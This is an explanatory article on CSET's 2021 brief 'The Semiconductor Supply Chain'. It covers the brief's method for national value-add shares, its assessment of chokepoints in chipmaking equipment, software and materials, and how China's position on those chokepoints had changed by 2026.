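# "The Semiconductor Supply Chain: Assessing National Competitiveness" (CSET, 2021): its findings, method and influence on US export controls

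## What is the report, and which parts of chipmaking does it cover?

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain: Assessing National Competitiveness* is an issue brief about the firms that make the world's computer chips and the countries those firms come from. Saif M. Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, which published it in January 2021. A chip is a small, flat piece of silicon that carries electrical circuits, now often with billions of tiny switches called transistors. The brief estimates how much of each stage of chipmaking firms from the United States, its allies and China control. It also identifies "chokepoints", which are items needed to make advanced chips. Only the United States and its allies produce these items, and China has little or no capability in them.

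### The authors, CSET and its funder

Khan was a research fellow at CSET. According to his CSET biography, he has degrees in law and physics and worked for a decade as an intellectual property lawyer. He and Mann had also written a CSET paper on AI chips in April 2020. CSET's web page for the report lists only Khan as author, but the document lists all three authors. CSET has since replaced the original PDF with an updated one.

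CSET opened in early 2019, two years before the report came out, under Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It started with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced the grant in February 2019. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $8 million in January 2021, the month the report came out, and $38.92 million that August. CSET put the total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. It also thanked the Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown for their support.

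The money came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that governments would face more and more decisions about AI and would make better ones with good advice. It also feared that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early, and it thought national security circles already focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could feed an arms race. CSET's chip papers are somewhat at odds with that last concern, since they recommend policies meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead. Khan's answer, in the accompanying policy brief, was that democracies in control of advanced chips could ensure that the technologies built on them were safe.

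### The question for policymakers

Chipmaking is hard to regulate because it is hard to understand as a whole. Khan and colleagues describe a half-trillion-dollar industry in which a single chip often goes through more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. A policy aimed at one firm or one step can have effects worth tens of billions of dollars elsewhere. "The Semiconductor Supply Chain" therefore aims to identify where a government could apply technology controls and where its options are narrower than it might think. One example of narrower options is packaging, which many American chipmakers do in China. The report calls this arguably a vulnerability for the United States.

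The report uses mostly 2019 data and assigns each firm's business to the country where the firm is headquartered, even if its factories are elsewhere. It covers all the major countries in the industry but focuses most on China.

### The stages of production

Research and development (R&D) comes first and supports every later step. Some of it is exploratory work on basic technologies that rival firms can share, and the rest is proprietary work on the next product. Private firms do most R&D, and the industry spent $64.6 billion on it in 2018. Production then has three steps: design, fabrication, and assembly, testing and packaging (ATP). These steps use four kinds of input. The table lists the steps and inputs, with some of the firms that Khan and colleagues name.

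| Segment | What it supplies | Some of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The layout of a chip's circuits | Nvidia and AMD (US), HiSilicon (China) |
| Fabrication | Chips formed in discs of silicon called wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US), SMIC (China) |
| ATP | Separate chips, enclosed and checked | ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US), JCET (China) |
| Semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) | The machines that make, package and test chips | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
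| Materials | Wafers, gases, light-sensitive chemicals and much else | Shin-Etsu and JSR (Japan), Merck (Germany) |
| Electronic design automation (EDA) | The software for designing chips | Synopsys and Cadence (US) |
| Core IP | Reusable blocks of design that other firms license | Arm (UK, then Japanese-owned) |

Design begins with a specification of what the chip must do in the phone or server that will use it. Engineers then draw up a scheme of connected components (logic design), turn it into a physical layout of components and wires, and check that a chip built to that layout would work. Until the 1970s they drew all this by hand. Chips now have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so the report gives EDA and core IP a chapter of their own even though they bring in little revenue compared with the other segments.

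The report gives most space to logic chips, which perform calculations, because they matter most for security. It gives less space to memory chips, which store data, and leaves out distribution and the products that contain chips.

### How a fab builds one layer

Factories called fabs make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A wafer producer grows a cylinder of silicon in a furnace and slices it into wafers, which are 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. The fab first forms transistors in the silicon, then lays metal wiring in insulating layers above them. A chip may have dozens of layers, and the fab makes them by repeating one cycle of steps with variations.

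The cycle starts with deposition, in which a machine covers the wafer with a thin film of the new layer's material, such as a metal or an insulator. The film usually builds up from a chemical vapour, atom by atom or molecule by molecule. For the newest chips it may be a single atom thick. Another machine, called a track, then pours on photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and spins the wafer to spread it.

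In the next step, lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light onto the photoresist through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern. The track dissolves the photoresist wherever the light has struck and bakes the rest hard, leaving a stencil on the wafer. Fine patterns need light of short wavelength. The older machines still on sale use light of 365 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The two most advanced kinds are the argon fluoride (ArF) immersion scanner, at 193 nm, and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, at 13.5 nm.

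An etching tool then cuts the stencil's pattern into the film underneath. Fabs mostly etch with gases because a gas can cut more in one direction than another, which lets it carve small, complicated shapes that liquids generally cannot. At other steps, an ion implanter uses an electric field to fire charged atoms into the silicon. These impurities change how well the silicon conducts where they land, and transistors depend on those differences.

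The fab then strips off the photoresist and cleans the wafer. Finally, it presses the wafer against a rotating pad coated with slurry to create the flat surface that lithography on the next layer needs, a step called chemical mechanical planarization. Throughout, the fab uses process control tools to measure the films and feature widths and to find defects. All this happens in rooms kept clear of dust. Khan and colleagues warn that this account is simplified, since each step has several sub-steps.

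The cycle helps to explain why the report sorts SME into dozens of categories and rates China's firms in each. The idea of a chokepoint is based on the fact that a fab cannot finish a layer if it lacks one kind of machine and has no substitute for it, however good its other machines are.

Assembly, testing and packaging (ATP) is simpler. Firms cut the wafer into separate chips, mount each on a frame with wires that connect it to other devices, seal it in a protective case and test it. The work takes a lot of labour and has the lowest barriers to entry in the chain, so firms historically located it in developing countries. According to the report, packaging was becoming more important because transistor density had grown much faster than the density of connections between logic and memory, and traffic between chips had begun to limit performance.

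### Nodes and business models

A chip's node is the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Nodes are named after lengths in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the last. The 7 nm node arrived in 2018 and the 5 nm node in 2020. The names are at best a rough guide for comparing firms. Intel's 10 nm chips, for example, had specifications competitive with TSMC's 7 nm chips. When the report came out, TSMC was producing 5 nm chips, which require EUV scanners. SMIC, the most advanced Chinese chipmaker, had reached 14 nm in small quantities.

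Firms organise chip production in two ways. An integrated device manufacturer (IDM), such as Intel, designs, makes and packages its own chips. A fabless firm designs and sells chips but pays a foundry (a fab that makes other firms' designs) to manufacture them, and often pays a third company to package them. HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, is fabless. TSMC manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910, a chip for training AI systems.

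All chipmaking was once closer to the IDM model, and Khan and colleagues list several reasons why much of it split between fabless design firms and foundries. Fabs became very expensive, and a design firm could compete without owning one. Transistors shrank at a predictable rate, so design firms could plan for what a foundry would be able to make, and EDA software standardized how they handed over their designs. Growing markets also rewarded specialists. IDMs keep an edge where design and manufacturing have to develop together, and memory chips still come only from IDMs because the two are so hard to separate. In 2019 IDMs sold $251.8 billion of chips and fabless firms sold $106.6 billion. In logic chips, though, foundries held more than 80 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity. A fabless firm can therefore be among the world's largest chip suppliers, as HiSilicon was, and still depend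 entirely on factories in another country.

### The companion papers

The report maps the industry and leaves recommendations to other CSET papers, three of which belong with it.

- *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China: Current Policies and Trends*, which Khan published in October 2020, sets out which chips, machines, materials and software US export controls covered at the time, and how officials handled licences.
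- *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan's policy brief of January 2021 and the companion brief from here on, takes the report's chokepoints and recommends what governments should do with them, export controls above all.
- *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by Will Hunt, Khan and Peterson (March 2021), asks what could help China catch up in SME, from subsidies and imported components to engineers returning from foreign firms, and how to limit it.

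### Controls already in place in January 2021

US export controls on the industry had gaps when the report appeared. Khan's October paper found that they covered some lithography and deposition machines but not etching tools, process control tools, EDA software or the graphics processors used to train AI. Officials had historically approved most licence applications, and US exports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China had more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. Two recent decisions had been much more restrictive.

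The first involved the Netherlands, which in 2018 licensed ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, to sell one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but US rules covered such a foreign-made machine only if American components made up more than 25 percent of its value. An audit found that the scanner was below that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020). So the officials lobbied the Dutch government, including the prime minister, who received a US intelligence report during a visit to the White House. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch did not renew it. Khan and colleagues call this a ban, although formally only a single licence had lapsed.

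The United States found a way to restrict Huawei without an ally's consent. It had put the company on its Entity List, a blacklist for exports, in May 2019, but foreign foundries could still make Huawei's chips. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The Federal Register (2020) gives the example of a foundry outside the United States whose essential equipment derives from certain US technology or software. That foundry needs a US licence if it makes a chip to a Huawei design and knows the chip is going to Huawei. Chips already in production could ship without this licence until 14 September 2020. Khan and colleagues expected that HiSilicon could lose its place among the world's ten largest chip suppliers if it lost access to TSMC.

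## How did it calculate each country's share, and how reliable are the figures?

Firms headquartered in the United States contributed 39 percent of the value of the world's chip supply chain in 2019, according to Khan and colleagues. South Korean firms contributed 16 percent, Japanese firms 14, Taiwanese firms 12, European firms 11 and Chinese firms 6. That leaves 2 percent for the rest of the world.

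Khan and colleagues estimated the value add of each segment of the supply chain, which is the part of the industry's total revenue that the segment contributes. They also estimated the share of each segment held by each country's firms. A country's total is the average of its shares, weighted by value add. In the table, the first three columns of numbers come from the report, and the last two show each share multiplied by the segment's value add.

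| Segment | Value add | US share | Chinese share | Points added to US total | Points added to Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | 1.5% | 96% | <1% | 1.44 | <0.02 |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 4% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fab tools | 14.9% | 44% | 1% | 6.56 | 0.15 |
| ATP tools | 2.4% | 23% | 9% | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 5% | 14.01 | 1.49 |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 7% | 12.67 | 2.69 |
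| ATP | 9.6% | 28% | 14% | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| Total | 100% | | | 38.4 | 6.0 |

China's column matches the printed 6 percent. The US column comes to 38.4 percent rather than 39, but the report rounds market shares to whole percentages, which could account for up to half a point. Design and fabrication together carry 68 percent of the weight, so the national totals depend mainly on two rows for which CSET had little direct data.

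### Dividing up $444.5 billion

An IDM such as Intel reports what it earns from chips, but not how much of that comes from designing, making or packaging them. Appendix A of the report therefore works out the split indirectly, in four steps.

1. Total revenue is $444.5 billion. This is the sum of chip sales by fabless firms ($106.6 billion), chip sales by IDMs ($251.8 billion) and sales of optoelectronics, sensors and discretes ($86.1 billion), which are simpler devices such as single transistors.
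2. ATP is $53.4 billion. Firms that package chips for others earned $28.2 billion, and an industry estimate gave them about 53 percent of all packaging work. The rest took place inside IDMs and foundries.
3. Fabrication is $248.1 billion. Foundries earned $70.0 billion, 85 percent of it ($59.5 billion) from fabless firms. That is about 56 cents for every dollar of chips the fabless firms sold. Khan and colleagues assumed that IDMs spend the same proportion, which gives $188.6 billion on IDM sales of $337.9 billion.
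4. Design is whatever remains, which is $143.0 billion.

They then subtracted the inputs that firms buy for each step.

| Step | Revenue | Inputs subtracted | Left for the step itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $143.0 billion | EDA $6.8 billion, core IP $3.9 billion | $132.3 billion |
| Fabrication | $248.1 billion | Equipment $66.4 billion, wafers $10.9 billion, other materials $19.0 billion | $151.8 billion |
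| ATP | $53.4 billion | Equipment $10.6 billion, packaging materials $16.8 billion | $26.0 billion |

Khan and colleagues took their total for 2019 semiconductor sales from the market research firm IC Insights, because their numbers for fabless firms and IDMs came from the same source. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles the industry's sales data, reported a lower total of $412.3 billion. The choice matters little, because even if the whole difference came out of design, the overall US share would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points.

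Because design is a remainder, it includes marketing, overheads and much of the profit on a chip, along with any error in the other two estimates. A fab uses its machines for years, but the appendix subtracts a year's equipment purchases from that year's fabrication revenue, as if the fab had used them up. In a year of heavy fab building, this makes toolmakers' contribution look larger and chipmakers' look smaller. Official statistics subtract fewer costs when calculating value added. NCSES's *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), from the US government's centre for science statistics, subtracts only energy, materials and purchased services from output. The 39 percent is a share of revenue, so it is not comparable with such figures.

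The treatment of materials probably understates Japan's share by a few percentage points. Khan and colleagues lacked country data for packaging materials and for fab materials other than wafers, so they counted both under ATP and fabrication. This credits the materials, which were worth $35.8 billion, or 8 percent of the total, to the countries whose firms buy them. According to the report, Japanese firms have 90 percent of the photoresist market and lead in packaging materials. If they supplied half of these materials, Japan's total share would be about 3 percentage points higher.

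### Estimating the national shares

Khan and colleagues measured each country's share of chip design by its firms' share of world chip sales, since the firm that designs a chip usually sells it. The 47 percent for the United States therefore means that US firms made 47 percent of those sales, regardless of where their engineers worked.

The fabrication shares combine three groups of firms: IDMs that make chips (weighted at 53.0 percent), IDMs that make optoelectronics, sensors and discretes (19.5 percent) and foundries (27.5 percent). Khan and colleagues used revenue for the first and third groups, and factory capacity as a stand-in for the second. This affects China more than most countries, because Chinese firms held 27 percent of the world's capacity for optoelectronics and 28 percent for discretes, against 9 percent for sensors. These simple devices probably account for more than half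 of China's 7 percent share of fabrication, so that share is a poor measure of China's strength in processors or memory.

A company's nationality can also be ambiguous. The report gives Europe 43 percent of core IP and Japan none, although Arm, which dominates the European share, had a Japanese owner. Core IP is such a small segment that counting Arm as Japanese would shift only about 0.4 percentage points of the overall total.

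### What if the assumption about IDMs is wrong?

The weakest assumption is that IDMs spend the same share of revenue on fabrication as fabless firms do. Fabless firms sell mostly logic chips, whereas IDMs also make memory, analog chips and simple devices, so there is no particular reason for the proportions to match. One can still defend the assumption as a way of pricing an IDM's own fabs at market rates.

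Khan and colleagues did not publish a test of this assumption, so the calculation here is new, though it uses their figures. If IDM fabrication was worth 10 percent less than they assumed, about $19 billion, or 4.2 percent of all revenue, would move from fabrication to design. US firms have 47 percent of design and 33 percent of fabrication, a difference of 14 points, so the US share of the total would rise by 14 percent of 4.2, or about 0.6 points. Taiwan's share would fall by almost as much, because Taiwan is much stronger in fabrication than in design. China's would fall by less than 0.1 points.

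The error could well be larger than 10 percent. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan et al., 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the US industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), put the gross margin of fabless firms at 50 percent for 2016 to 2019. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of producing the goods, so fabless firms spent about half their sales on fabrication and packaging combined. CSET's ratio implies they paid 56 percent to foundries alone. If packaging takes 12 percent of sales, as in Appendix A, fabrication would take nearer 38 percent, about a third less than CSET assumed.

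Cutting the figures for all fabrication by a third would raise the US share to about 41 percent and lower Taiwan's to about 10 percent, behind Europe's, and China's to between 5 and 6 percent. The method is rough, but the United States stays far ahead and China stays last of the six under any plausible version of this assumption. The smaller gaps, such as the single point between Taiwan and Europe, are not reliable.

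### Where the firms are and where the factories are

Counting by headquarters makes a much bigger difference. By that count, US firms had 33 percent of fabrication, but Khan wrote in the companion brief that only 10 percent of the world's fab capacity was in the United States. Part of the gap is explained by the fabs American chipmakers own abroad. The rest arises because the 33 percent is mostly a share of revenue, while capacity is the number of wafers a fab can process, whether they carry expensive processors or cheap sensors.

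China's share, by contrast, is smaller when counted by ownership than by location. Khan estimated that 20 percent of world capacity was in China in 2020, but foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of that. Chinese firms therefore had less than 12 percent of world capacity, and CSET estimated their share of fabrication at 7 percent. Similarly, of the ten largest packaging businesses in China, three were Chinese and six were the in-house operations of American IDMs, whose work the report counts as American.

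Which basis is better depends on what a government wants to know. To work out which firms it can forbid to sell to China, it needs to know where they are headquartered, or at least which laws apply to them. Headquarters are nearly irrelevant if it is worried about an earthquake or a blockade. CSET wrote the report mainly with the first question in mind, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that headquarters may not fully capture national competitiveness.

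A single average can hide a country's dominance in one type of chip, as it does for Taiwan. Its firms had 19 percent of fabrication, less than South Korea's 22 percent. But Varas and colleagues found that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. (Intel's 10 nm lines fell just outside that category.) These chips took up only 2 percent of all fab capacity, so Taiwan's near-monopoly barely affects its industry-wide share, though it matters more than that share to anyone who needs the newest processors.

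The report's capacity data include some Chinese capacity that did not yet exist. Chinese firms have 8 percent of the world's memory fabs in the data, but less than 1 percent of memory chip sales. According to an endnote, part of this capacity was "aspirational" and due to start up soon. The data for nodes of 45 nm and below have a related flaw, because Khan and colleagues counted a whole fab if it made, or planned to make, any chips at those nodes. Both problems inflate the capacity charts but have little effect on the headline 6 percent, which relies on capacity only for optoelectronics, sensors and discretes.

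### The BCG-SIA study

Varas and colleagues published national totals for 2019 in April 2021, three months after CSET. Like CSET, they counted design, EDA, core IP, equipment and materials by headquarters, but they counted fabrication and ATP by factory location. They argued for $50 billion of US incentives to build fabs, and factory location is the natural basis for that argument.

| Country or region | CSET | BCG-SIA |
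|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 38% |
| South Korea | 16% | 16% |
| Japan | 14% | 14% |
| Taiwan | 12% | 9% |
| Europe | 11% | 10% |
| China | 6% | 9% |
| Other | 2% | 4% |

The two studies report similar shares outside Taiwan and China, but the close match for the United States is largely a coincidence, because two differences between the studies offset each other. Varas and colleagues gave the United States only 12 percent of fabrication, compared with 33 percent in the CSET report, which lowered its overall share. But they also gave fabrication less weight (19 percent of the industry's value, against CSET's 38) and design more (56 percent, against 30), which raised the US share because US firms dominate design.

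Neither set of weights is authoritative. In another chart, Varas and colleagues put design at 50 percent and fabrication at 24 percent. They were also dividing $290 billion of value added rather than the industry's total sales.

If only the fabrication shares in CSET's formula are replaced with the BCG-SIA shares, which are based on location, the US total drops from 38 percent to about 30 and China's rises from 6 to between 9 and 10. Counting packaging by location as well, where Varas and colleagues gave China 38 percent, raises China's total to about 12. These estimates are rough because they mix capacity with revenue, but the change is far larger than anything the assumption about IDMs could plausibly produce. The claim that China contributes "only 6 percent" is true of Chinese companies but understates how much chipmaking happens in China.

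### Newer figures

CSET has kept updating the data behind the report, but not the national totals. In October 2022, its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) launched the *Supply Chain Explorer*, an interactive map of the supply chain for advanced logic chips that draws partly on the report's data. A major update in July 2025 replaced most of the 2019 market sizes and shares with 2024 figures and added shares for individual companies. Some inputs still have figures from 2019 or 2022. Much of the new data comes from a commercial database of chipmaking equipment.

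The Explorer still assigns market share by headquarters, now explicitly the headquarters of a company's ultimate parent, and ETO warns against using it to locate production. It shows shares for each stage and input but does not combine them into a figure like the 39 percent. It also does not keep older data for comparison, although ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reported changes in toolmakers' shares between 2019 and 2024, including Chinese gains.

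CSET used sales to measure design, so the most recent figure comparable with its original table is the US share of chip sales. US firms had about half of the $630.5 billion market in 2024, according to SIA's annual factbook (2025). In *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, LaRocca (2026), SIA's director of market research, put their 2025 share at 53.4 percent, or $425 billion out of $795.6 billion, the highest since 1984. LaRocca attributed the market's growth largely to AI.

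Replacing the 47 percent US share of design with 53.4 percent, and changing nothing else, would raise the US total by about 2 points, to just over 40 percent. This would be a partial update at best, because the market has nearly doubled since 2019 and the AI boom has surely changed both the segments' weights and countries' shares of them.

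## Which chokepoints did it find, and which still hold in 2026?

Khan and colleagues graded Chinese firms on dozens of products, down to individual types of machine. The four grades were high (internationally competitive), moderate, low, and minimal or none. A product counted as a chokepoint if Chinese firms received one of the two lowest grades, advanced chips required it, and only the United States and its allies made it. Chokepoints in SME included lithography, inspection and testing tools, atomic layer etching, advanced deposition and some ion implanters. Those outside SME included EDA, core IP, photoresists and fabs for the most advanced logic chips.

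The authors graded by judgement and gave no formula. Much of their evidence on Chinese tools came from the makers' websites, so they often wrote "purportedly". Market share had little effect on the grades. Chinese toolmakers, including AMEC, had only 2.9 percent of the market for machines that etch insulators, but China's etching tools got the top grade because TSMC was using AMEC's at its 7 and 5 nm nodes.

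The line between moderate and low grades was not strict. Khan and colleagues graded Chinese photomasks moderate because SMIC could make them for 28 nm chips, but still called photomasks a major chokepoint because no Chinese firm could make them for the newest nodes. Planarization machines also had a moderate grade, yet Khan listed them as a chokepoint in the companion brief. It is safest to read each chokepoint as a claim about the most advanced version of a product, whatever grade the whole category received.

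### What makes a chokepoint last

An endnote to the report lists four features that make a chokepoint more robust. The item is a physical object that is hard to steal or copy, and it is expensive. Making it takes tacit know-how, which engineers learn on the job and cannot easily write down. It also has few suppliers, especially where high capital costs and economies of scale keep others out.

EUV scanners have all four. One costs about $123 million, weighs 180 tonnes and has 100,000 parts. Only ASML makes them, and it relies on specialist suppliers such as the German firms Zeiss, for mirrors, and TRUMPF, for lasers. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older lithography machines, were not trying to develop EUV. ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010, and by Khan's account the technology became viable for mass production only in 2020.

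EDA software is a strong chokepoint in terms of know-how and suppliers, but a weak one because it can be copied. Synopsys alone had more than 5,000 EDA engineers, compared with about 300 at all Chinese EDA firms combined. But vendors often install the software on customers' own networks, where Khan warned it is easy to pirate. A cut-off would do little about copies already in China, but it should matter more with each new node. EDA software has to match the process of the fab that will make the chip, and the leading chipmakers share their process details early with the top US vendors.

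Fabs use up photoresist, so Khan compared it to printer ink cartridges. A fab that cannot buy new scanners can keep running its old ones, but a fab without photoresist soon loses output. In July 2019, Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chip materials to South Korea, which put Samsung's fabs at risk. Japan withdrew the photoresist controls that December. By then, South Korean firms had started looking for other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the other restricted materials, and developing their own.

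The United States could also lose leverage if its toolmakers moved production abroad, even if China made no progress. CSET examined this risk in a later brief, *Preserving the Chokepoints* (2022). Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, said that it did half of its manufacturing in Singapore. Most of the reasons for such moves, including foreign acquisitions and closeness to Asian customers, predated the recent export controls, but CSET warned that unilateral controls could add another.

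### Why small markets can matter most

A segment's leverage depends more on how much production would stop without it, and how long a substitute would take to develop, than on its value add. Sales of EUV scanners came to $3.1 billion in 2019 (about 25 machines at $123 million each), or 0.7 percent of the industry's $444.5 billion in chip revenue. ArF immersion scanners brought in another $5.8 billion, or 1.3 percent. Khan and colleagues still ranked advanced lithography as the top chokepoint for China, because fabs need immersion scanners to mass-produce chips at 28 nm and below, and EUV scanners to do so at 5 nm.

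Having a sole supplier does not make a product a chokepoint either. A single American firm made all the machines that mark wafers with identifiers, a market worth $500,000 a year. Khan and colleagues considered this unimportant because China could easily develop such a simple machine.

### The findings of 2021 and the position now

| Item | China's position in the 2021 report | Latest evidence | Stage reached |
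|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | No capability | A prototype that has made no chips; a 15-watt light source shown in October 2026 | Prototype |
| ArF immersion scanners | No capability, but a 28 nm tool in development | Domestic machines in production since about July 2026, roughly five a year | Very small-scale production |
| Other SME | Strong in most etching, low to moderate in much of deposition, minimal in inspection | Growing sales in etching and deposition by August 2026 | Volume production, with gaps at the leading edge |
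| EDA | Low; US firms had 96% of the world market | Three foreign-owned vendors still had over 70% of China's market in 2025 | Commercial products, mostly for parts of the design process |
| Photoresists | Low; Japan had 90% of the world market | Japanese firms still led in 2025 | Volume production of older grades |
| Advanced logic | SMIC at 14 nm, 6,000 wafers a month | SMIC making 7 nm chips, and a somewhat denser successor by late 2025 | Volume production, output undisclosed |

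### ArF immersion scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), then China's leading lithography firm, planned to introduce an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2021 or 2022. Khan and colleagues correctly cautioned that even a working prototype could be years away from mass production. Production of Chinese immersion scanners began only around July 2026, when the programme was moving towards "limited commercial deployment", according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. (DUV, or deep ultraviolet, machines include ArF immersion scanners.)

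In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) put Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Khan had expected SMEE's scanner to process less than a third as many wafers as the best commercial ones. If the new machines are similar, five of them can do the work of fewer than two from ASML. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) nevertheless cited reports of "mass production", and in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, Killian (2026) saw the possible start of a second semiconductor supply chain.

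SMIC and Huawei are testing a scanner from a different Shanghai firm, Yuliangsheng, with Huawei using its own production lines, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Financial Times and relayed in Stanciuc (2026), *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Huawei also invests in lithography suppliers and helps them get their machines into fabs. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, described Huawei as the project manager of an effort in which thousands of vendors and customers have to coordinate. But the scanner's projection lenses come from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is correct, China can now assemble an immersion scanner but still needs a German company for one of the hardest parts, so the chokepoint has moved from the machine to its components.

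### EUV scanners

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. In August 2026, James still described China's effort as a prototype that had made no chips.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source that it described as 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that mass production was three to five years away, with power and long-term stability as the main problems. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* also judged it years from viability, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was unconvinced that China was close.

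The low power matters because photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so a weak source slows the scanner. ASML demonstrated a 250-watt source in 2017, which was roughly what chipmakers wanted for mass production. Exposing a wafer with a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long, all else equal.

CSET estimated in January 2021 that China would not develop a commercial EUV scanner for at least a decade, and might never. That forecast runs to 2031 and has held so far. It now looks less likely to hold, because the estimate of three to five years, counted from October 2026, ends between 2029 and 2031. But that estimate covers only the light source, which must also work with the mirrors and the rest of the machine at a cost and error rate that a fab can accept. A latecomer may still need less time than ASML did, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have built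 such a machine.

Chinese announcements in this field also have a mixed record. In 2018, state media reported that a lithography machine using 365 nm light could draw 22 nm features. Khan and colleagues thought the report was probably not credible, because the figure did not fit the known capabilities of such machines.

### Advanced logic without EUV

According to Khan and colleagues, the lack of EUV scanners already prevented China from building capacity more advanced than 7 nm. SMIC was still some way short of that limit, with capacity for 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, about 0.2 percent of world logic capacity at 16 nm and below. It planned to reach 35,000 wafers a month. In the first quarter of 2020, the 14 nm node accounted for only 1.3 percent of its revenue.

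SMIC has since reached 7 nm. In September 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a 7 nm SMIC processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made it with imported immersion scanners and multiple patterning, in which the fab exposes the same layer several times with different masks. This gives finer features but adds steps, cost and chances for error. TSMC had also made its first 7 nm chips with immersion scanners, so the result was consistent with the report's forecast and did not show that China could do without foreign lithography.

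The limit has since loosened slightly. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a denser SMIC process, called N+3, in a newer Huawei phone chip, but found it still well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC does not publish its output at these nodes, so there is no official figure to compare with the 6,000 wafers of 2021.

Limiting China to 7 nm was never going to be a very tight constraint. Khan estimated that chips slightly less advanced than 5 nm would cost less than twice as much as 5 nm chips for the same work, whereas chips slightly less advanced than 16 nm would cost five times as much. These estimates assumed normal production, but SMIC's extra patterning steps presumably make its chips more expensive.

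### Other equipment, software and photoresists

Chinese toolmakers have made their clearest gains in etching and deposition, where James found that they now outsell the American firm KLA. KLA is a weak benchmark for these tools because it is mainly an inspection company. When the report came out, the leader in etching was another American firm, Lam Research, with 60 percent of the market. Inspection would be a harder test for China, whose firms had no more than 3.4 percent of the market in any category of wafer inspection in 2019 and made no tools to inspect or repair photomasks.

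In EDA, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics) still had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Empyrean, the strongest Chinese vendor in 2021, offered a full set of design tools only for certain analog and mixed analog-digital chips. China's weakness in photoresists has also lasted. The best Chinese photoresist on sale in 2021 was suitable for 150 nm chips and older. Chinese firms have since started to sell some ArF grades, but in 2025 chipmakers still bought the most advanced grades mainly from Japan.

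### Memory chips

Khan and colleagues judged that memory chip design was "unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China". Memory chips were easier to make than logic chips and more like a commodity. Producers competed mostly on price, which suited Chinese firms. This was a good forecast for ordinary memory. ChangXin was then building capacity for 3 percent of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers. It reported about 4 percent of world DRAM sales in its share prospectus of late 2025, which made it the fourth-largest producer.

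The forecast did not include high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical connections running through them, and it sits beside the processor in the same package. AI chips need it because they would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. China was still well behind them in late 2025, so HBM fitted the report's definition of a chokepoint. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its AI chips for 2026 would use HBM of its own design, but the announcement is weak evidence of large-scale supply.

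The difficulty of HBM is largely in stacking and connecting the chips. The report's section on packaging described the links between logic and memory as a growing bottleneck, but the report did not relate this to its view of memory. Defending the forecast as a statement about design alone would therefore be generous.

### China's hold on raw materials

China has chokepoints of its own. In 2019 it accounted for 95.7 percent of the world's primary production of gallium, 83.6 percent of tungsten and 82.0 percent of magnesium. Khan and colleagues also listed ten materials that the United States did not produce: antimony, arsenic, carbon, fluorine, gallium, indium, tantalum, tellurium, tin and tungsten.

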